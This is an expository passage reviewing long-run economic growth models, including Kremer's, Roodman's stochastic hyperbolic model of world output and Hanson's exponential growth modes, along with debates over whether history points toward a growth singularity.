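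The population densities fit the theory less well than the ranking of technology does. Tasmania may have had more people per square kilometre than mainland Australia, although Kremer replies that more than half of the mainland is desert. The Tasmanians also lost skills, such as making tools from bone. This fits the general idea that small groups are at a disadvantage, but technology never declines in Kremer's equations, so he would have to add a rate of forgetting to allow for such losses.

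Kremer also tried to predict the population densities. He chose the value of g that matched the Old World's density, and the model then predicted 0.034 people per square kilometre in mainland Australia, close to the estimate of 0.026. For the Americas it predicted 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimated density. The chosen value of g was also about six times what his regressions implied, a gap Kremer attributes partly to the regressions' assumption that ideas could spread between regions. With a larger starting population, and with sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

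He gives two more examples, Britain and Japan, which fell behind after the sea separated them from the mainland and advanced when immigrants brought better technology. These examples are better evidence for the value of contact than for that of a large population. The isolated regions make it hard to believe that technology improves at the same pace everywhere, but we cannot use five cases to separate the effect of population from that of geography, or to get a useful estimate of B.

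### How much premodern growth came from invention

In Kremer's model, all lasting growth comes from new ideas. Garfinkel thinks this exaggerates the role of invention before the industrial revolution. His example is China between about 200 and 1800 CE. As he remembers a history of the Chinese economy, much of its growth came from new crops, first early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later plants from the Americas. The Chinese also turned marshes and hillsides into fields, while larger markets and changes in property rights led to better use of land and labour. Improvements in machines and farming methods seem to have mattered less.

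Roodman answered that economists already count much of this as technology, a word they use for anything that raises the output people get from given inputs, including institutions and culture. A larger population might improve these faster too, because it is likely to contain more societies trying different arrangements, which others can copy. Garfinkel was not persuaded that institutions and culture change mainly through an accumulation of ideas. He suspected that deeper structural forces shape them.

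Roodman's answer works better for crops than for land. Any number of farmers can plant a new variety of rice once they have seed, and its spread from Champa to China is the kind of borrowing the model relies on. Draining a marsh adds to the stock of land, which the model treats as fixed, and each new field can feed only a limited number of people. This kind of growth doesn't necessarily speed up as population rises. Kremer similarly suggests that people settling new land, or biological evolution, may be why some of his regressions show more growth before 200 BCE than the model explains.

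Garfinkel also describes a strange implication of the theory for a hypothetical larger Earth in 10,000 BCE, with as many people as today, all living as hunter-gatherers. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, these hunter-gatherers would soon have faster growth than the modern world, because they would have as many inventors and easier inventions to make. Garfinkel admits that this stretches the theory unfairly, but the implication follows from the equation when φ is below 1 and g is the same in both worlds. Writing, schools and organised science can make a difference only by raising g, which the basic model holds constant.

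### Why China did not industrialise first

Britain industrialised first, though one might expect the most populous country to have done so if more people produce more ideas. According to Garfinkel, Britain produced an extremely disproportionate share of the period's important inventions. China was about as advanced at the start and had roughly thirty times as many people, but historians usually think its technology hardly progressed over the same years.

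Kremer replies that the relevant population is everyone who can share ideas, which need not be a single country. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) although it has fewer people, because it is better at using inventions from elsewhere. As long as ideas eventually spread, the model does not predict which country will grow fastest. The example of China therefore does not refute it, but comparisons between countries in contact cannot support it either. The evidence has to come from the world as a whole, for which early population estimates are largely guesswork, or from the few regions that were cut off from the rest.

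Kremer also considers whether poverty makes people less inventive. If a population grows without improvements in technology, average income falls, and each person's contribution to research may fall with it. If land's share of output is a third, total invention would decline only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. A country with customs that favour large families could therefore be populous, poor and less inventive. Over the long run, however, population in the model grows because technology has improved, so more people do not mean lower incomes.

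Institutions also affect how much people invent, and Kremer accepts that differences in institutions may matter more than population when one compares countries or short periods. He assumes that these differences average out over thousands of years, which is reasonable if good and bad institutions come and go at random. If institutions improved permanently at some point, g would rise permanently too, and the record would include faster growth that population did not cause.

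Christiano thinks Britain's lead is the kind of random variation to expect in a process that takes thousands of years. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, he pointed out that China's population also grew exceptionally fast in the eighteenth century, and he thought China had a good chance of returning to rapid innovation within about 500 years. Garfinkel replied that crops from the Americas and expanding trade explain much of that growth. He cited estimates that China's industrial output fell by half between 1600 and 1840, and its income per person by about a quarter. In his view, almost all economic historians think China was not close to an industrial revolution. Christiano accepted that description of China in 1800 but did not think it ruled out an industrial revolution there some centuries later.

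## Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Kremer tested the feedback between people and ideas on population figures alone. Roodman applied the same kind of equation to output, which he considers a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. He also borrowed a method from financial mathematics to allow for chance. His paper is dated June 2020 and uses data up to 2019. He posted it on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, in May 2026. The paper is the strongest statistical case for a hyperbolic trend in world output, and Roodman is unusually open about where it fails.

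### Random shocks in a hyperbolic economy

The obvious way to fit a hyperbolic curve is to plot output against time and choose the curve closest to the points. Von Foerster and his colleagues did this with two thousand years of population figures. This method assumes that the errors at each point are independent, so a plague in one century would have no effect on growth in the next.

In a hyperbolic economy, a single shock has a lasting effect. Suppose B = 1 and growth is 1% a year, so the singularity is 100 years away. If an epidemic then destroys a fifth of output, growth falls to 0.8% and the time left rises to 125 years. Output stays below its original path from then on because of that one event, so treating the later shortfalls as independent errors will misestimate both the curve and the precision of the fit.

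Kremer's regressions avoid part of this problem because they relate growth in each period to population at its start. But they add shocks only at the end of each period, so they leave out how a shock during the period affects growth in the rest of it. This omission matters more when observations are further apart, and Kremer's are anywhere from a few years to 700,000 years apart.

Roodman compared the two methods on artificial histories for which he knew the true value of B, 0.552. Both came close on average, but estimates from the Kremer-style regression varied nearly three times as much, with a standard deviation of 0.136 against 0.05. (He had generated the histories with his own equation, so his method was bound to do better.)

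### The equation

Roodman's equation adds two terms to the hyperbolic one:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, and dY is its change over a very short time, dt.

The term s·Y^(1+B) generates the hyperbolic growth, and Roodman interprets it as reinvestment. People put some of what they produce into tools, skills, children and new techniques, which raise later output.

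The term δ·Y represents depreciation. Tools wear out and people forget techniques, so δ is normally negative and the economy loses a fixed percentage each year. With only these two terms, reinvestment would exactly offset depreciation at some critical size. A smaller economy would shrink, and a larger one would eventually explode.

The last term stands for wars, epidemics, lucky inventions and everything else the equation leaves out. dW is a tiny random step, as likely to be up as down. Over a year these steps add up to a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and over four years the standard deviation is 2. The constant σ converts the steps into changes in output.

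Roodman uses the square root for convenience. It allows a change of variable, X = Y^(−B), that turns the equation into one the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and economists later applied to finance. Roodman could therefore use exact formulas for the probabilities. But the square root makes B control the size of the shocks as well as the speed of growth, and he warns that this may misstate how random history has been.

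The distortion seems to be large for the modern economy. Dividing the last term by Y shows that percentage shocks grow with the size of the economy, in proportion to Y^(B/2). His preferred estimates imply that the standard deviation of annual growth was about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and about ten percentage points in 2019. In his data, annual growth stayed between −1% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. His preferred fit uses only one figure per decade for those years, so it doesn't reflect how smooth annual growth has been.

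Given output at one date, the equation gives a probability distribution for output at the next, however long the gap. Starting from $397 billion in 1700, for example, it gives a range of values for 1820, when estimated output was $741 billion. Roodman chose the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole series of output estimates most probable. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, based on HYDE's error ranges. Each forecast starts from the previous actual figure, so a plague that reduces output in one century also reduces the forecast for the next.

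### The estimates

The preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE. Roodman thinks that language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, changed how inventions spread, so he is reluctant to apply one equation to the periods before and after it. From 1950 he uses one figure per decade, plus 2019, because annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse. The return to trend after a boom would make it look as though a larger economy grows more slowly, which would bias B downwards.

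This leaves 35 observations, from which he estimates that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from output in 2019, half of the futures it generates reach infinite output by 2047, the median year of explosion. The median has a standard error of 8 years and a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. That range allows for imprecise estimates of the four constants, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

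Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model, however, the chance that the economy never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
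| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| Preferred data, older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 | not given |
| Preferred data, older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 | not given |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | not given |
| DeLong's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 | not given |
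| Population only, from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |

B is well above 0 in every row. Roodman also tested the equation against one with a single constant growth rate and decisively rejected the constant rate. That was an easy test to pass, however, since nobody believes the world economy grew at one rate for twelve thousand years. He did not run the same test against Hanson's model, which has several periods of exponential growth at different rates.

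To test whether bad ancient data were driving the result, Roodman raised or lowered all the figures together, changing the older ones more. One version cut the figure for 10,000 BCE by 63% and the figure for 1 CE by about half, and the other multiplied them by 2.7 and 2.1. The projected date of the explosion moved by only three or four years. The test covers estimates that are consistently too high or too low, but not an error in a single figure, such as the one for 1 CE, which can reverse the apparent speed-up before 1500.

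DeLong's series gives a median explosion year of 2022, and no explosion occurred by then. That series ends in 2000, so Roodman also ended his own there for a fair comparison and got a median of 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data pushed the median sixteen years later, to 2047. This is roughly the shift to expect when an accelerating curve is repeatedly fitted to an economy that has stopped accelerating.

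Roodman's fits that go back a million years imply that economic takeoff was unlikely. He puts output in one million BCE at $50 million, which is below the critical size of about $77 million in the fit with annual data. An economy that small would probably have dwindled away, and the model gives a 98% chance that it would never have taken off. Only one of 99 simulated histories took off. He suggests that humanity may simply have been lucky, in which case only people in a history that took off would be around to fit the model. The other possibility is that the model leaves out too much, which he thinks is certainly true.

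For population alone, B is about half of Kremer's estimate of 1.03, and the explosion is more than a century later than for output. Von Foerster and his colleagues, whose data ended before the fall in world fertility, had put infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. (The choice of day suggests that they were joking.)

The model does much worse with income per person. Roodman fitted it to average world income, which gave a B of 1.70, and to income in France, his stand-in for the most advanced economies, which gave 0.95. In both cases the median simulated history starting in 10,000 BCE explodes by 6600 BCE. Actual income stayed close to subsistence for thousands of years after that, because population growth absorbed the gains from better technology. A one-variable equation cannot represent this, and the same few constants have to fit both a long flat stretch and a sudden rise.

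The good fit for total output therefore hides a change in what was growing. Until about 1800 the series mostly tracks population, and after that rising income per person accounts for much of the increase.

Roodman also uses B to estimate the returns to research. Under some simplifying assumptions, φ is approximately 2B − 1/(2B), or about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. Measured in the same way, recent American data give about −3. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in the last fifty years, but sees no clear trend over the longer period. However, he derives φ from the growth curve by assuming that the feedback produced the curve, so the estimate is not separate evidence for the feedback.

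### Where the model fails

In 10,000 simulated histories starting from 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because Roodman had fitted the model to the same figures, and the simulated histories vary so widely that it isn't hard to stay near the middle. In a sample of twenty that Roodman plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE while others have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

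Roodman's step-by-step tests are more demanding. If the equation is right, about a tenth of observations should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution predicted from the previous observation, and likewise for every other tenth. Where one observation falls in its predicted distribution should also not help predict where the next will fall. The preferred fit passes the test for an even spread, although with 35 observations only a large departure would cause it to fail. It fails the test for independence, with a p-value of 0.007. The fits with annual data fail both tests.

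The model's errors tend to go in the same direction for several observations in a row. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was high in its predicted range, and higher in that range each time. From 1960 on, observed output was progressively lower in its predicted range.

Roodman then repeated the exercise using only earlier data to predict each observation, which is closer to a real forecast. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data now included the faster growth of the preceding decades. All four observations from 1990 to 2019 were low relative to the model's predictions. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long-run pattern implies.

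The fitting procedure often failed to find a solution on data ending before about 1500, evidently because there were too few observations. The ancient figures therefore cannot establish the curve by themselves, and the model underpredicts the period that contributes most to its steepness. Both problems matter for the dispute over whether the industrial revolution was part of an older trend.

A rough calculation shows how actual growth diverged from the fitted curve. The middle column below gives the growth rate from Roodman's fitted constants, s·Y^B, at the start of each period, ignoring random shocks. The last column gives average growth over each period in his data.

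| Period | Growth on the fitted curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

For a century after 1870, the world economy grew much faster than the model predicted. Because predicted growth depends on the economy's size, the extra output raised the model's predictions for later decades. Actual growth fell instead, and since about 1980 it has been below what the model predicts.

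### Growth in 2019 and since

The rule that the time left before the singularity equals 1/(B × growth rate) gives a quick check on the forecast. In 2019, a singularity in 2047 was 28 years away, so with B at 0.55, growth would have had to be 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. This rough calculation ignores random shocks, but the fitted constants give a similar figure, about 7%. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%, less than half the rate the forecast requires.

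The forecast of 2047 thus assumes that growth returns to the long-run curve almost immediately. If the economy instead began to accelerate from its actual growth rate in 2019, with the same B, the rule would put the singularity in the early 2080s.

Growth has not moved towards the curve since then. World output fell in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and rebounded the next year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose growth rates Roodman used to extend his series beyond 2010, has since reported growth similar to that of previous decades. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) gives world growth of 3.3% in 2024. According to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF estimated growth of 3.4% in 2025. The Australian Industry Group (2026) reports the IMF's July forecasts as 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

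On the path to a singularity in 2047, growth would have been about 8% in 2024 and nearly 9% in 2026. AI has affected recent growth, but on a smaller scale. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reports that demand for AI is raising growth in countries that supply the technology, while war is slowing growth in energy-importing countries.

These years do not refute the model by its own standards. On the path to 2047, output would be about two-thirds larger in 2026 than in 2019, whereas growth of 3% a year makes it 23% larger. With the fitted shocks included, a shortfall of that size falls somewhere in the lowest fifth of the outcomes the model predicts. But the shortfall is unremarkable only because the model allows for shocks far larger than the modern economy has experienced. The four observations before it were also low.

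### What the infinity might mean

Roodman takes the impossible forecast as a sign that the equation leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up, rather than as a reason to discard the equation. He suggests three candidates for the missing factor.

Inventions take time to appear and spread, which is one reason output cannot become infinite, though it could still become enormous. AI is the most plausible way Roodman can see for output to grow that large.

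Roodman's model also leaves out people's choices about how to respond to growth. Its equations fix the shares of output that people consume and invest, or let them vary with technology in a set way. People who saw a rapid expansion under way might save, spend or work differently. Fixed shares do little harm in a model of an economy that settles into a stable pattern, but they are hard to defend when economic conditions change radically.

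The remaining candidate is nature, because production is limited by the supply of energy and can also damage resources that later production depends on. Roodman explored this damage with a more detailed model, in which output depends on technology, capital, labour, skills and natural resources. Growth still exploded when he held resources fixed. He then started the model with plentiful resources, which renewed themselves by 0.1% a year while production used them up.

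At first the growing stock of resources helps, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. But as output soars, it consumes resources much faster than they renew. The stock collapses and output falls to almost nothing. Roodman hopes that this is unrealistic, since people might switch to clean energy or protect their water before it ran out. The simulation shows that a model can match the long acceleration without predicting infinite output, so that prediction is not enough reason to dismiss all accelerating models. It also shows that collapse could follow the same history.

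Roodman draws a broader conclusion from the detailed model: an economy whose inputs all depend on output is unstable. He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles all four inputs over a generation, output rises to 4, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. There is then four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation each input gains four units, going from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed the same, output would only have doubled each generation.

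The same mechanism can produce decline when depreciation outweighs reinvestment. In one pair of simulations, Roodman set the starting levels of technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 in one economy and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy nearly stagnates for a long time and then explodes around 1800, while the second never escapes poverty.

Economists have usually avoided this instability by assumption. In Solow's model, labour and technology grow at rates set from outside, however rich the society becomes, and output settles into steady growth as a result. Roodman finds this implausible over thousands of years, and he thinks there is no equally simple theory of why growth in the leading economies has been so even for two centuries. Charles Jones suggested that it comes from steady population growth, but in the United States population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7%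 in the 2010s, while income per person went on rising at much the same pace. (A growing number of researchers might have made up the difference.)

However, the instability depends on every input responding to output. Roodman's algebra allows steady growth when some inputs do not, especially if technology is one of them. His equation for GWP has no separate term for labour, so it cannot account for the fact that richer societies stopped having more children. In the equation, output still feeds back into growth as it did when they had more.

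Davidson gives the forecast limited weight for a related reason. In a summary for Coefficient Giving, he notes that the model predicts explosive growth in only a couple of decades, but he thinks the demographic transition ended the feedback that produced the curve.

Roodman's fitted equation implies that an explosion in world output by 2100 is almost certain. Davidson estimated a probability of at least 10% that advanced AI will drive explosive growth this century.

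## One long acceleration or a few separate jumps

Roodman's single equation underpredicts nineteenth-century growth. Many writers instead describe a growth rate that rose a few times and otherwise stayed roughly the same. In their account, growth was very slow among hunter-gatherers, faster once people took up farming, and faster again with science and industry.

### Hunting, farming and industry

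Hanson (1998) turned this description into a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper he revised several times in 2000. A growth mode is a long period with its own roughly constant doubling time. His series of 54 data points starts two million years ago. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to study output over such a long period, where others had studied population.

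In the version of May 2000, Hanson first added several exponential curves together, so that a fast-growing one would start small and eventually outgrow the rest. He needed four curves to get a good fit. One of them doubled every 58 years, and he could not connect it with any recognisable kind of economy. It seemed to be there only to make the change from farming to industry slow enough. He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that can make a transition fast or slow:

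C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and C is total output. If a = 1, C is the sum of x and y. If a is very large, C is whichever of x and y is larger, so the economy switches to the new growth rate as soon as y overtakes x. As a approaches zero, the transition becomes arbitrarily slow.

The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a/(x^a + y^a) on the new mode. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. When farming is ten times the size of hunting, the economy's growth rate is therefore more than 99% of the way to the farming rate. When industry is ten times the size of farming, the economy's growth rate is only 55% of the way to the industrial rate.

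| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Speed compared with the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | over 9.2 by 2000 |

(The mode before hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.)

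Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming.

Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. These are presumably errors in the logarithm of output, which he fitted, because ancient output strays from a steady 909-year doubling by much more than 1.7%. The comparison also favours Hanson's model because it has eight adjustable constants, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

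In Hanson's fitted model, the growth rate is a tenth of the way from the farming rate to the industrial rate shortly after 1800, and it takes about 430 years more to get nine-tenths of the way. His last "jump" is therefore a gradual acceleration that is still under way. The industrial rate, a doubling every 6.3 years, is almost 12% a year, which the world has never had. The model gives growth of between 5% and 6% in 2020, while actual growth has stayed near 3%. Part of the gap comes from the data, because Hanson kept the fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods, which DeLong himself called somewhat arbitrary. But the adjustment adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year on average after 1800. A model of separate modes can thus overpredict modern growth, just as Roodman's model does.

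### Forecasting the next mode

To estimate how fast another mode would be, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as an earlier one had. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. If a mode with the longest of these began to affect growth noticeably in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

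The close agreement between the three figures is less impressive than it looks because one of them depends on the brains of prehistoric animals. The sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but the same method then gives doubling times ranging from about 18 days to four years. Hanson's forecasts also varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short online announcement from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000), says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

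The date of the next mode is harder to predict. Hanson asked when industry would have multiplied output as much as an earlier mode had. Industry matched farming's 7.6 doublings in 1976 and hunting's 8.9 in 1996, but no new mode had appeared by the time he wrote. Matching the 16 doublings of brain size would take until 2072. He also tried counting only the doublings that occurred while a mode was the largest, which moved the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that the next mode would probably arrive within a century, but the dates depend heavily on what one counts.

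Hanson checked his method by fitting the curves to data ending in 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The model with adjustable transitions predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the changeover to industry in about 2060. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as the one from the full data. Hanson took this as a sign that growth rates are easier to predict than dates. However, the industrial mode had already begun by 1900, so the test gives little reason to trust a forecast of a mode that has not yet started.

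### The Industrial Revolution as a one-off transition

Garfinkel calls Hanson's model the neatest alternative to hyperbolic growth, but his own hypothesis is less specific. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he proposes that the growth rate rose once, over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and that this rise did not continue an older trend. Perhaps a barrier disappeared, the economy reached a tipping point, or a new feedback began. He thinks earlier growth was probably irregular rather than steadily exponential, with some rough upper limit on how fast an economy could grow.

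He found that an exponential curve fits the old population figures better than proportional hyperbolic growth does from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. If he includes the figure for 10,000 BCE, both fit about equally badly. He would not call accurate premodern data consistent with hyperbolic growth if the estimate of B were significantly below 0.5. His range for B using data up to 1700 reaches about 0.5, so even by this standard the old figures are close to consistent with hyperbolic growth.

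Garfinkel's case rests more on how different the economies were. Before people burned coal on a large scale, nearly all their energy came from plants, which they burned, ate or fed to animals. Wind and water could turn a mill, but nobody could store that power or send it elsewhere. This limited how much energy each person could use, and fossil fuels removed the limit. Garfinkel also points to modern countries. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, mainly because of institutions. He argues that if bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, similar barriers might once have held back every country.

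Coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain the faster growth of 1500 to 1800. Garfinkel accepts this and turns to the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade enriched England and pushed up its wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. England also had cheap coal to run them. Industry then supported more research, growth began to sustain itself, and other countries copied the results.

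Garfinkel named seven differences between farming and industrial societies, including education, transport, finance and attitudes to progress. This long list did not convince Christiano. If all seven affect growth, something has to explain why they changed together, because changes at different times would produce a gradual acceleration. Garfinkel replied that we can believe they changed within a few centuries without knowing why, and that historians often describe one as causing another. Allen's account connects several of them, but it starts with growth that was already unusually fast, and Christiano thinks that earlier acceleration is most of what a forecaster wants to understand.

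### Would smooth growth look any different?

Christiano's main objection to the three-exponential model is that it needs too many constants. Hanson's preferred model has eight, compared with four in Roodman's equation. A model with more constants can match more histories, so a good match is weaker evidence for it. Christiano also thinks people consider the three-exponential model mainly because they already believe that farming and industry were revolutions. Garfinkel distrusts population figures based on scholars' impressions, so in Christiano's view he should not rely on similar impressions when choosing a model. Garfinkel called this a fair point but still gave the historians' accounts some weight.

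Christiano also says that three exponentials fit the data since 1500 terribly. World population growth kept rising for centuries after 1500, whereas a switch between two constant rates would produce a single rise. Hanson's results support this objection. A plain sum of three exponentials fit visibly worse, and he had to add either a fourth curve or a very slow transition. Garfinkel answers that a transition spreading unevenly from country to country need not look like the sum of two exponentials. That is reasonable, but a hypothesis that allows almost any shape of transition predicts little about these centuries.

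The apparent jumps could also be chance. In a hyperbolic economy with random shocks, growth surges in some periods and stalls in others, and historians may later call the surges revolutions. Christiano fitted curves to several random growth models and found that two joined exponentials often fit well even when the underlying process was smooth. He thinks the regional radiocarbon studies show a similar pattern, because each has its surge at a different time. Garfinkel replies that researchers usually suggest the same trigger, intensive farming, though he is unsure whether they identify it independently of the surge.

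A smooth curve can look hyperbolic even if the growth rate rose only once. Garfinkel suspects that when something has recently begun to grow much faster, its growth rate has usually changed just once, and that extending a hyperbola would give bad forecasts.

Small-scale evidence does not settle the question either. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that each invention gives a limited boost. Tractors help the first few hundred farms enormously and later ones less, until every farm has one. When many such boosts come close together, total growth looks smooth. An invention's effect also depends on the size of its industry. Even a major improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.

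Gradual changes in one part of an economy can similarly produce a fairly abrupt change in the whole. In Christiano's example, if the amount of food people gather stays level while the amount they grow rises steadily, total food barely increases at first, then grows faster once farming supplies a large share of it. He thinks the same could happen with a small region, or with an automated part of the economy, that doubles every year or two. Once that region or sector reached a tenth of world output, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth. This is close to Hanson's picture of a fast mode growing unnoticed inside a slow one.

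### What counts as a good fit

Roodman objected that much of this argument has no agreed standard. Suppose that

output = f(t) + e

where f(t) is some curve over time and e is the error. If e can be anything, every curve fits, including an outline of the Manhattan skyline. A claim about fit therefore has to include a rule for the errors, such as the usual one that they are independent.

Hanson does not state a rule for the errors in his model. He reports that his largest errors come in waves lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so errors at neighbouring dates are alike. Roodman's model does state a rule for its errors, but they fail its own test of independence. Nobody in the exchange fitted both models to the same data with a stated rule for the errors in each. Christiano predicted that Roodman's model would do better on China's population history, the only series he thought could provide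 evidence on its own.

Roodman concedes it is quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, partly because of the radiocarbon studies and partly because his own model underpredicts output in 1820. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over.

Roodman wants a simple theory of why the jumps happen. In a sum of exponentials, every growth mode exists from the start and becomes visible only once it has grown large enough. Hanson's sum of four, for example, has an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years and became the largest in 1903. Extended back to 1 CE, its output would have been worth less than a trillionth of a cent. Roodman would prefer an equation in which the present state of the economy determines how it changes next.

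Day and Walter, in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, model population, technology and social infrastructure as passing through phases that can switch or collapse, and they calculate the probabilities of different histories. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. If the second suggestion is right, jumps come more often as the economy grows. Over a long enough period, this would look much like a hyperbolic trend with large random shocks, and the two readings would differ mainly in their predictions of how uneven growth will be.

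### When productivity growth began in England

England has unusually good records, so it offers a closer view of the period in dispute. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. With a fixed amount of land, more workers means lower wages unless productivity rises. In the simplest version of their model,

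log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. They estimate α from the Black Death, which killed much of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Any change in wages that population does not explain is then a change in productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose substantially. By 1630 both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels, so productivity had apparently not improved in more than three centuries. After that, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

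The evidence that productivity growth rose after 1600 is stronger than the evidence that there was no earlier trend. The estimate of "zero" for the earlier period means anywhere between −1% and 1% a decade. In Kremer's model, if land's share is a third, the world's average population growth from 1 to 1500 requires productivity growth of only 0.2% a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the slow growth implied by Kremer's figures is within their range. Their model also assumes that average productivity growth is constant between a small number of breaks, so it would represent a gradual acceleration as a series of steps.

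The size of the nineteenth-century break depends on how important land is assumed to be. If its importance stays constant, productivity grows by 16% a decade after 1800. The 5% estimate comes from a version in which land's effect on output falls by about half between 1760 and 1860, as steam engines replaced energy sources that needed land. Output grew just as fast in either case. However, the decline in land's importance supports Garfinkel's view that industrial economies worked differently, because Kremer's basic model holds that importance constant.

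The timing does not fit a single leap caused by steam, since growth began about two centuries before it sped up again. Other researchers date the start of growth differently. In a series by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, income per person in Britain rises slowly from 1270, while in one by Gregory Clark, English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. England was also a small part of the world, so a sharp change there could have raised world growth only gradually as other countries followed.

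The English estimates also imply that a trend is hard to recognise in any one region. Population responded so slowly to income that it took more than a century to recover half of its losses after a plague. Modest productivity gains could therefore keep wages high for centuries before population growth brought them down again. The authors think this could explain golden ages such as those of ancient Rome and Song China. Someone living through one could easily have mistaken it for the start of lasting growth.

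### What each reading implies for the future

If growth has followed one noisy acceleration, more acceleration is likely, probably within a few doublings of output. Christiano takes roughly this view, though he gives stagnation more weight than he would based on the long-run pattern alone, because growth has been slowing for decades.

If history consists of separate growth modes, another could begin with little warning and at an unknown date. Garfinkel thinks that a forecaster who was certain of this model, and knew only that growth had jumped twice, should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, but he doesn't say when it would happen. Roodman adds that Hanson's reasoning allows for more than one further jump. A mode that doubled output every two weeks could give way to another within days, so a series of jumps can also lead to a singularity.

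The estimated chance of a jump this century depends on whether the time between jumps is measured in years or in doublings of output. One commenter thought this difference explained part of the dispute. Two jumps in 12,000 years, at a constant chance per year, imply a chance of less than 2% in the next hundred years. But output has doubled only about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, according to Roodman's figures. If the chance is constant per doubling and output grows 3% a year, the same two jumps imply a chance of about 40%. Measuring in doublings also makes the recent record more discouraging for anyone expecting a jump, because output has doubled nearly four times since 1950 without any lasting acceleration.

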